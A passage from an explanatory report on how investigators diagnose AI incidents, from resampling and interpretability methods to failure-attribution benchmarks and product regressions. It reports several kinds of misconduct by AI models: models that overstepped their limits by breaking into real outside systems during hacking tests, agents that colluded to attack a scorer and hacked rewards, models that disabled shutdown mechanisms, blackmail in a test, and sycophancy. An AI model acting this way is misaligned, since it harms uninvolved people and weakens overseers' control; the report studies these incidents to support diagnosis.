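The charge is strongest on the process causes. OpenAI limits its report to technical lessons and says it is reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. Mowshowitz asserts that a team saw the message board in May and decided not to intervene, halt work or tell senior staff. OpenAI confirms only that a team observed the activity. Training and a clear reporting route might be enough if the team failed to recognise what it had seen, but if it deliberately chose not to act, OpenAI needs to examine its incentives and who had the authority to stop work.

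## Finding out why the model acted as it did

People need to know why a model misused a server or a reporting route before they can repair the model, though they can repair the server or the route without knowing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that oversees it. The deletion looks the same in the log whether the model was confused or meant to escape oversight. If it was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will get around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive defences.

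In September 2026, Anthropic published its attempt to answer this kind of question about the four incidents that its record searches had found.

### Anthropic's four incidents

All four incidents happened in the misconfigured hacking tests, where Claude had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's systems and was wrongly told it had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and in the most aggressive run it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target, broke into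 an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for quitting did not work, and the model then broke into an outsider's machine. In each run, the model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident last and has studied it in less depth than the others.

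### Four methods and their limits

Anthropic's researchers relied mainly on reading each model's chain of thought alongside its actions. This can suggest explanations that reviewers would not otherwise think to test. For example, Opus 4.7 treated the real company as a permitted target because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network. But the chain of thought may leave out a motive that affected what the model did.

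The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions by cutting a transcript off at a chosen action, inserting a message from a human and collecting the model's reply. They did this on a copy, so they could repeat it many times from the same point. The wording of the question affected the answers. "What's going on?" often produced a different account from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

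A question can also prompt a thought that the model did not have during the run. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that it had authorisation. When the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them. The model could evidently work this out when prompted, but its answers do not show that it had done so before attacking.

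A third method examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, and the "template lens", which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In the Mythos 5 run, the model explicitly referred to a simulation alongside 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real, although the model had not written this. The lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

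These results are weak because autoencoders can invent explanations and the lens scores only single words. When Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions, some of the autoencoder's output described it as "building a justification for continuing". That may reveal a hidden motive, but Anthropic points out that it may only describe the visible text, in which the model was arguing that its surroundings were simulated.

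Resampling is the only one of the four methods that tests a cause by changing it. The researchers edit a transcript, run the model many times from the edited point, and use another model to judge how often the first still takes the harmful action. The edits can't reproduce the original environment perfectly, and in replays of several steps a Claude model has to make up the tool results. The transcript also already contains the model's earlier misbehaviour, so in each replay the model may partly be continuing it.

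Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But that experience doesn't make either method reliable, since both depend on the model being able to identify why it acted and reporting it honestly. A reviewer should give resampling more weight when checking whether a particular fact in the transcript affected an action.

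### Measuring the effect of an edit

The effect of an edit is the change it makes in the probability of the action:

effect = P(action | edited transcript) − P(action | original transcript)

For the refund agent, the effect of adding the missing sentence to the shortened instructions was 2.8% − 41%, or about −38 percentage points.

Anthropic ran this test on Opus 4.7, starting from a part of the transcript where the model had found the real company. Graders counted how often it went on to act against the company's site, and distinguished reading from more aggressive steps, such as changing data or trying to get past a login.

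| Version of the transcript | Reading only | More aggressive steps | Any action | Effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% | |
| Added: a registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% | −2 |
| Added: a notice on the site denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% | −46 |
| Added: an operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% | −69 |

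The percentages all fit whole numbers of replays out of 48, so Anthropic probably ran 48 for each version. If the replays were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect runs from about −64 to −28 points, so the reduction is clearly real. The interval for the registration record runs from −21 to +17, so the record may have had a moderate effect that the test was too small to detect. With the operator's message, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

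The results support Anthropic's view that the attack depended on the model assuming it had permission. They are also evidence that the prompt contributed to the attack by not listing the permitted systems.

Opus 4.7 already said in 89% of its follow-up answers that the company was real, so the registration record gave it little new information. The result therefore doesn't show that the model did not care whether the company was real. A better test would remove the signs of reality, for example by giving the company an invented name. Anthropic made such an edit to the research model's transcript, at the point where the model had stopped its attack. The model backed off in 5.5% of replays of the original text and in none of the replays with a fictitious company.

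The experiment also can't establish what Opus 4.7 believed. An operator's message is an order, and a model can obey an order without changing its view of the facts. The notice on the site both denied access and indicated that the system was in live use, so the test does not fully separate the effect of lacking permission from the effect of the system seeming real. Neither edit explains why the model failed to check for itself. In replays of key moments, it questioned the site's ownership or its own authority in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers asked it to weigh the possibilities, it gave an average probability of 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Attacking a site that has a one-in-four chance of belonging to an uninvolved company is reckless, even if the model sincerely thought it probably had permission.

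Inserting text can also change a model's behaviour simply by interrupting the run. Researchers wrote the opening of the research model's next piece of reasoning at the same point in its transcript. The model always backed off when the opening called the target real, and never did when it called the internet simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. The neutral opening is therefore the fair baseline, and against it, calling the target real raised the rate by 86 percentage points rather than 94.5.

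### How Claude Mythos 5 treated signs of the real internet

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the researchers tested whether it could recognise evidence that it was not. They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, without the earlier context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the run itself, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in its reasoning in only about 1% of cases. It treated the output as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified its actions.

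The gap probably overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run had to raise the matter itself. Excluding the cases where it said nothing changes little, since it recognised a real system in only about 1.5% of the rest. More seriously, the copies had not read the prompt, which falsely stated that there was no internet access. A person who trusted that statement would also have taken many real websites for fakes. A third group of copies could be given the prompt and the tool output but none of the model's earlier actions. Their answers would show how much of the gap came from Anthropic's mistake in the prompt.

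The false prompt cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, because the prompt stayed the same while the model's answers changed. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that they might. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after the harness replaced the long history with a summary for the second time. The rate had fallen after the first summary, so shortening the history does not reliably restore the model's judgement, and the content of the summary may matter more.

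Editing the transcript to add stronger signs that the internet was real changed the model's written reasoning but not how often it acted outside its intended environment. When the signs were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which its reasoning allowed that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the added signs.

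When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package. So its view of the environment did affect its actions, but only when the text left no room for doubt. A careful person would have stopped much earlier, because even a small chance of harming strangers outweighs a test score.

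The researchers also inserted a message limiting the model to the systems named in its task, and varied only how far back the message appeared.

| Model turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect after three of the model's own turns. Anthropic calls this momentum: the model continued partly because it was already continuing. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The percentages are consistent with as few as 20 replays per row. With samples that small, the fall from 90% to 40% is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller differences between one, two and three turns could be. The researchers did not test longer gaps in this experiment, but the result gives little reason to expect an instruction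 at the start of a run to restrain a model 1,800 actions later.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July diagnosis

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning how far their behaviour matches what their developers and users intend. Its reasons were that the prompts had ruled out internet access, the models had described real systems as parts of an exercise in their reasoning, and hacking tests often contain realistic details. The newest of the three models then known to be involved had also stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behaved better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

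The September work undermined two of those reasons. The experiments on Mythos 5 showed that its statements about a simulation were poor evidence of why it acted. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The encouraging stop was unusual. In replays from the moment the research model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 13 stretches, or 130 actions, to have an even chance of stopping (1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52). If instead each decision to continue made the next much more likely, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Because a single transcript shows only one way a run could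 have gone, reviewers should replay the reassuring moments as well as the alarming ones.

Part of the July diagnosis still holds. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents, and another experiment points to a fault in the harness. The researchers gave the research model a command for ending a task it could no longer complete, and promised no penalty for using it with a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The Opus 4.6 version had repeatedly tried to quit during the actual incident. Some of the apparent determination in these transcripts may therefore be due to the test providing no way to quit.

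### Mistake or misalignment?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a bad action as misalignment if the system knew that it violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Anthropic's cases don't fit either definition well. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission, and Mythos 5 kept going even though its own reasoning allowed for the possibility of harm. Anthropic also calls the behaviour recklessness, which covers these cases because it means continuing to pursue a task despite the possibility of causing harm.

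The essay urges caution about attributing bad motives to models, and lists ten cases in which worrying behaviour seemed to have a more benign explanation. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing their maths problems. In another, removing one instruction about the model's goals cut Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail in a test from 86% to 18%. The ten cases were chosen to support the essay's argument, so they do not show how often suspicion is misplaced. The blackmail case is only partly reassuring, because a model that resorts to blackmail after a nudge from its prompt is still dangerous, and 18% is still a substantial rate.

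A better way to judge a motive is to work out what each explanation predicts. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same problem, starts its investigations by generating hypotheses and offers six test environments for practice. The essay describes a worked case. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to submit a small code change, but errors already present in the code blocked it. In 13% of runs the model forced the change through without fixing them all, against its instructions. The researchers considered three explanations:

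- If the model was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If it misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes advise leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did.
- If it knew that the developer would disapprove, it might hide the cheating by choosing a narrower review of its work. It never chose the narrow review more often after cheating.

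They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were cautious about the last result because the model might have misunderstood the review option or recognised that it was being tested.

The same reasoning helps with the disputed motive in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that its agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If the agents had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped on the first night, when they worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They continued because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. This supports METR's view, though some agents may have had both aims.

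METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the cheating research would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. By the essay's definition, this is a clearer case of misalignment than any of Anthropic's. But the evidence is the agents' chain of thought, and METR had to rely on unreliable AI assistants to read much of it. A reviewer could test the explanation by editing an agent's transcript to state that the scorer checks only the final answer, then resampling to count how often the agent still joins the attack. Nobody can do this with the main model while OpenAI keeps it deactivated.

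### Tracing the behaviour back to training

Both companies searched their reinforcement learning records to find out how the model's behavior had developed, because an edit can only show what would have stopped it.

OpenAI found that agents had received positive rewards for taking forbidden shortcuts. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library by sending test inputs to a hidden original, but it found a way to reach the original and submitted a copy. In another, an agent had to set a post on a mock social media site to a particular time, but its interface had no control for that. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and used them to change the time.

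Tasks without an intended solution are especially likely to teach such shortcuts. Suppose a model attempts such a task 16 times. One attempt succeeds through a forbidden shortcut and scores 1, while the others fail honestly and score 0. Many training methods compare each score with the group average, which is 1/16 here. The shortcut is 15/16 above the average, and each honest failure is 1/16 below it, so training makes the shortcut more likely and giving up honestly less likely. If the task had been solvable, honest solutions would have earned the same reward and could have displaced the shortcut.

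This may help explain the rise in infrastructure probing that OpenAI's lookback found during training. The same pressure existed in the test itself, where agents used their message board to discuss tasks that, in nearly all cases, no model had solved. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the board. An agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to use its whole allowance, so to separate the effect of difficulty from that of working longer, OpenAI would have to compare agents that worked for equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks.

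The message board may have a separate origin in training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In some training runs, agents used improvised channels even when the tool was switched off. OpenAI believes that the models generalised from the official tool to these channels, and that training then reinforced the habit.

All this evidence is observational. It shows that the behaviour earned rewards and became more common, but not that the rewards caused the later attack. Anthropic came closer to an experiment by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then placing it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an error range of roughly 26% to 52%, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. So training that encourages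 reward hacking can lead to this kind of attack. But the simulation used deliberately easy exploits and Anthropic's model rather than OpenAI's, so it doesn't show how much reward hacking contributed in OpenAI's case.

#### The search for a cause in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. A classifier flagged mild forms of it, such as arguing that a forbidden step was technically allowed, and the share of training episodes flagged fell from 3.4% early in the model's reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in the process. A behaviour that training rewarded would normally become more common, as OpenAI's probing did. However, Anthropic is unsure how closely these mild forms relate to the severe form in the incident.

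The nearest match was a group of episodes, about one in 4,000, in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Most came from computer-use tasks in which flaws had made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the websites were mock-ups, but training on many simulated worlds may teach a model to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. This is a plausible contributing factor but an incomplete explanation, because late in training Claude Opus 5 made the same excuse more often than Mythos 5 on these tasks (0.21% against 0.14%), yet it later showed much less biased reasoning in Anthropic's tests.

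The best evidence concerns training that Anthropic left out of the model it released. Anthropic had made some tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on early forms of these tasks, and another without them but with penalties for asking unnecessary questions. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release.

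Anthropic later measured the effect by training from a checkpoint saved midway through the model's reinforcement learning. A model grader scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Average score (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| Shared checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Version trained with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |

Ordinary training lowered the score by about 1.1 points from the checkpoint, and training with the extra tasks lowered it by about 2.4. The difference of about 1.3 points is the effect of adding the tasks, analogous to the effect of an edit. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and thinks the omission probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

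The score does not measure how often a model attacks outsiders, so it cannot show that the other version would have left the public repository alone. Most of Anthropic's older models had worse average scores than Mythos 5, at about 4.5 to 5.9, so biased reasoning alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 went so far. Its greater ability may also have mattered, since a weaker model with the same bias might have failed before harming anyone.

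The decision to release the model was a process cause of the incident, in addition to the technical cause. Staff saw a clear gain in usability and a small decline in alignment that could have been due to chance. If a company accepts every apparent decline of that size, real ones can accumulate over several releases. Repeating the alignment tests until the uncertainty is smaller than the decline that matters would reduce this risk.

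### Finding the responsible agent and step

Anthropic's incidents each involved a model working alone. Other systems divide a task among several agents, such as a planner, a searcher and a checker. When such a system returns a wrong answer after a hundred steps, a reviewer needs to know where to start looking for the cause. Researchers are trying to automate this search, which they call failure attribution.

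*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A transcript consists of steps h₁ to hₙ, each the output of one agent. The mistake step, e, is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which a method identifies e exactly. Agent accuracy requires only that the predicted step belong to the same agent as e. If the planner produces steps 2, 9 and 15 and the mistake step is 9, a method that picks step 15 is counted as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy.

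Most of this work starts from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs, 126 from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Human experts worked over several rounds to agree on which agent and step were responsible for each failure. The original study tried three ways of using a language model to find the error: having it read the whole transcript at once, judge it step by step, or repeatedly narrow down the part that contained the error.

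By October 2026, newer methods performed better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which models how an error spreads through later steps. Of the methods compared, EMFA had the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, but every method still identified the right agent much more often than the right step. Direct screening by a language model, one of the simpler approaches, named the right agent in 53% of the hand-built runs but the right step in only 19%. On the algorithm-generated runs, the figures were 42% and 29%.

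Small differences in score on this dataset mean little because the sample is small. The 19% is 11 of 58 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 31%. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-4o, so the failures are also dated, and newer models may fail in subtler ways.

Exact accuracy can understate how useful a method is, because a reviewer who starts reading two steps from the error will probably still find it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore also reports accuracy with a tolerance, which counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the labelled error.

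Larger datasets get their labels from failures that researchers create deliberately. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. They know which step caused each failure because they changed it themselves, just as an edit in a resampling test identifies a cause. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method on both kinds and removes dataset information that would reveal where the inserted errors are. It also withholds the correct answer, which makes the test more realistic because investigators of real failures often don't have it.

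These tests only partly fit incident reviews, because they usually involve finding one decisive step. Aegis-Bench, another collection described in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), has 24,843 inserted errors in 9,533 failed runs, about 2.6 per run, and real incidents can be even more complicated. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent started the main message board by asking for help with its task. METR found that other agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, so removing that message might have changed little.

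The definition also equates failure with a wrong final answer. A refund agent that breaks the rules by paying a late claim may still complete the customer's request, so the definition would not count this as a failure. A reviewer would first have to define the forbidden payment as the failure, then look for the step that led to it.

At their current accuracy, attribution tools are best used to suggest where to resample. Suppose a tool attributes the failure to step 40, where a searcher misread a date. The reviewer replays the run from that step 20 times with the original text and 20 times with the date corrected. If 16 of the original replays fail and only 3 of the corrected ones do, the correction lowers the failure rate by 65 percentage points, and the misread date was probably a contributing factor. If both versions fail about equally often, the reviewer should try another step.

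## Diagnosing failures in products already in use

To replay a run, a reviewer needs a transcript in which something visibly went wrong. Users of a released product often supply much less, perhaps only a complaint that its answers have been worse since last week. The company may have changed a dozen things that week, so reviewers first have to find out which one caused the problem.

### Isolating the change

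The reviewer starts by listing everything that changed before the complaints began, including changes that seemed too small to announce. Six kinds of change are common in AI products, and a different comparison isolates each one.

| What changed | Comparison that isolates it |
| --- | --- |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets) | The same requests to the old and new models, with the same prompt |
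| Prompts | The same model with one line removed or restored |
| Routing (which servers or model handle a request) | The same requests sent directly to each group of servers |
| Hardware | The same model and software on each type of chip |
| Settings, such as how long the model reasons | The same model and prompt at the old and new values |
| Harness | Old and new versions of the harness around the same model |

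The reviewer then compares affected users with unaffected ones. Looking at one factor at a time can mislead, as in this invented example of complaints per 1,000 sessions.

| | Old servers | New servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old app | 4 (in 9,000 sessions) | 12 (in 1,000 sessions) |
| New app | 4 (in 2,000 sessions) | 12 (in 8,000 sessions) |

Overall, the new app draws more complaints than the old one (10.4 per 1,000 sessions versus 4.8) only because its users reach the new servers more often. On the same servers, the two versions do equally well.

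As in the refund shop example, the reviewer tests such a suspicion by running the same requests through two setups that differ only in the suspected factor. The last step is a rollback, which returns the product to its earlier state. If the company reverses several changes at once, the problem stops for users, but nobody learns which change caused it. Rolling back half the servers first leaves the other half for comparison, but some users then have a faulty product for longer.

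OpenAI's Codex team worked through much of this list in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn a function on for some users, and moved all employees to the customers' setup. An improved feedback command let them trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it. They tested every version of the app from 0.40 onwards, two months of prompt changes, and each type of hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse, so OpenAI retired it. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

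The engineers found no single large cause, but they did find that more sessions had become long enough for Codex to compress the conversation into a summary. Their tests confirmed that performance fell as compressions accumulated in a session. A reviewer who looks only at recent code changes could miss such a cause because it depends on how people use the product. Tibo gives no test scores or sample sizes, so outsiders can't tell how large a decline could have gone unnoticed.

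### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | Start | Known extent | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix from 4 September |
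| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | Rollbacks, on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests to those servers. The output corruption came from a wrong setting on one type of chip, Google's TPU. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) that made no sense in context, so a Thai word could appear in the middle of an English answer.

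The compiler bug had the longest history. To write each token, the software ranks the candidates by probability, and Anthropic used a shortcut that found the top candidates approximately. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later found the cause: parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens highest. In August they corrected the precision and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a fault in the shortcut, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A list of changes should therefore include every removed safeguard. The bug was unusually hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

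#### Why tests and complaints did not settle it

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, and Claude solves 80% of them normally but only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Even if 16% are misrouted, the expected score falls by 3.2 points, which a comparison of two single runs could miss. A test that bypasses the production servers would not show a routing error, so Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

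Many users complained, but their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some of these users were affected much more than others. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load change, which looked routine. The timing alone could not have identified the cause, because the company had made two other harmful changes in the preceding four days.

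Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the work further. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked examples to reproduce a fault. With a record of the server, chip type and software version behind each request, a reviewer could still compare groups of requests without reading any conversations. The reviewer would also need a measure of each group's response quality, and user ratings could provide a rough one.

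Some of the rollbacks are better evidence of a cause than others. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as a precaution. That was a reasonable repair, but it doesn't establish that the bug had affected the model. The other two faults did affect Sonnet 4, and Anthropic began repairing them within two days of each other, so a later drop in complaints could not distinguish their effects.

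Anthropic did not publish what share of requests the output corruption or the compiler bug affected, or how much worse the affected answers were. Its status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, although according to the linked postmortem, the routing fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

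| Change | In effect | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers |

Anthropic could quickly rule out the weights and the servers because developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Finding the faults inside the product took longer. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic believes the same bug explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because it also stopped the software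 from reusing stored input.

Two unrelated experiments hid this bug from Anthropic's staff. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the app displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact version customers have, as OpenAI did with Codex six months earlier.

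The word limits passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If a company runs 20 evaluations, it should expect about one to cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. But this drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give a margin of error. The word limits can't explain the complaints from March, which came before Anthropic added the limits.

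According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in effect between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had updated the app. If complaints fell that week and rose again afterwards, that would support the diagnosis, while steady complaints would suggest a fourth cause. Anthropic could have checked this, but it published no complaint counts.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort and announced the change inside the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in return for much shorter waits. Anthropic also writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is consistent with this change only if the default setting does not count as part of the model. Most users kept the default. Fortune (2026) reports that several users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses and cancelled their subscriptions. Lost trust also makes diagnosis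 harder, because diagnosis can depend on users' reports. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples with making the repairs possible.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and welcomed OpenAI's later, fuller explanation, which he compared to a good postmortem of an outage.

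OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

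Two changes that each pass testing alone can cause a failure together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that favour agreement score them 0.4 and 0.9. If one change gives those other signals 15% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.645. If a second change adds another 15%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68. Engineers who tested each change separately would see the honest answer score higher both times.

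OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before launch, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good metrics and decided to launch. The metrics were less independent of the model's training than they appeared, because OpenAI's trials with users also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on those.

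By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Going back to the old model shows that the fault lay somewhere in the update, but not which changes caused it. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Testing it would mean training versions that each leave out one change, and others that leave out two, since OpenAI suspects a combination. That is far more expensive than deleting a line from a prompt. OpenAI also gives no figures for how much more the model flattered people or how many testers were uneasy, and it doesn't say who decided to launch.

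### Grok's changed instructions

Faults in a prompt take less work to trace. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 23:00 Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly restored outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, so the shutdown came at about 15:00 the next day. xAI said it had noticed the posts that morning, which means it left Grok running for at least three more hours.

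xAI then removed parts of the instructions in a series of experiments and identified three responsible passages, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. It is easy to see how that combination could turn a hateful post into a hateful reply. However, xAI published no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each passage.

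Grok's public instructions also changed at about the same time. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated them over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 9 July, Musk gave another explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI could separate the effects of the two changes by running the same posts through four versions of Grok, with and without the outdated passages, under the old and the new public instructions. If Grok produced offensive posts only when both changes were present, reversing either one would stop those posts but leave the other cause in place.

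xAI deleted the outdated code and began publishing the new system prompt. Outsiders can now see changes to that text, but they would not necessarily see another fault in the code that adds instructions to it.

### An agent that deleted its users' files

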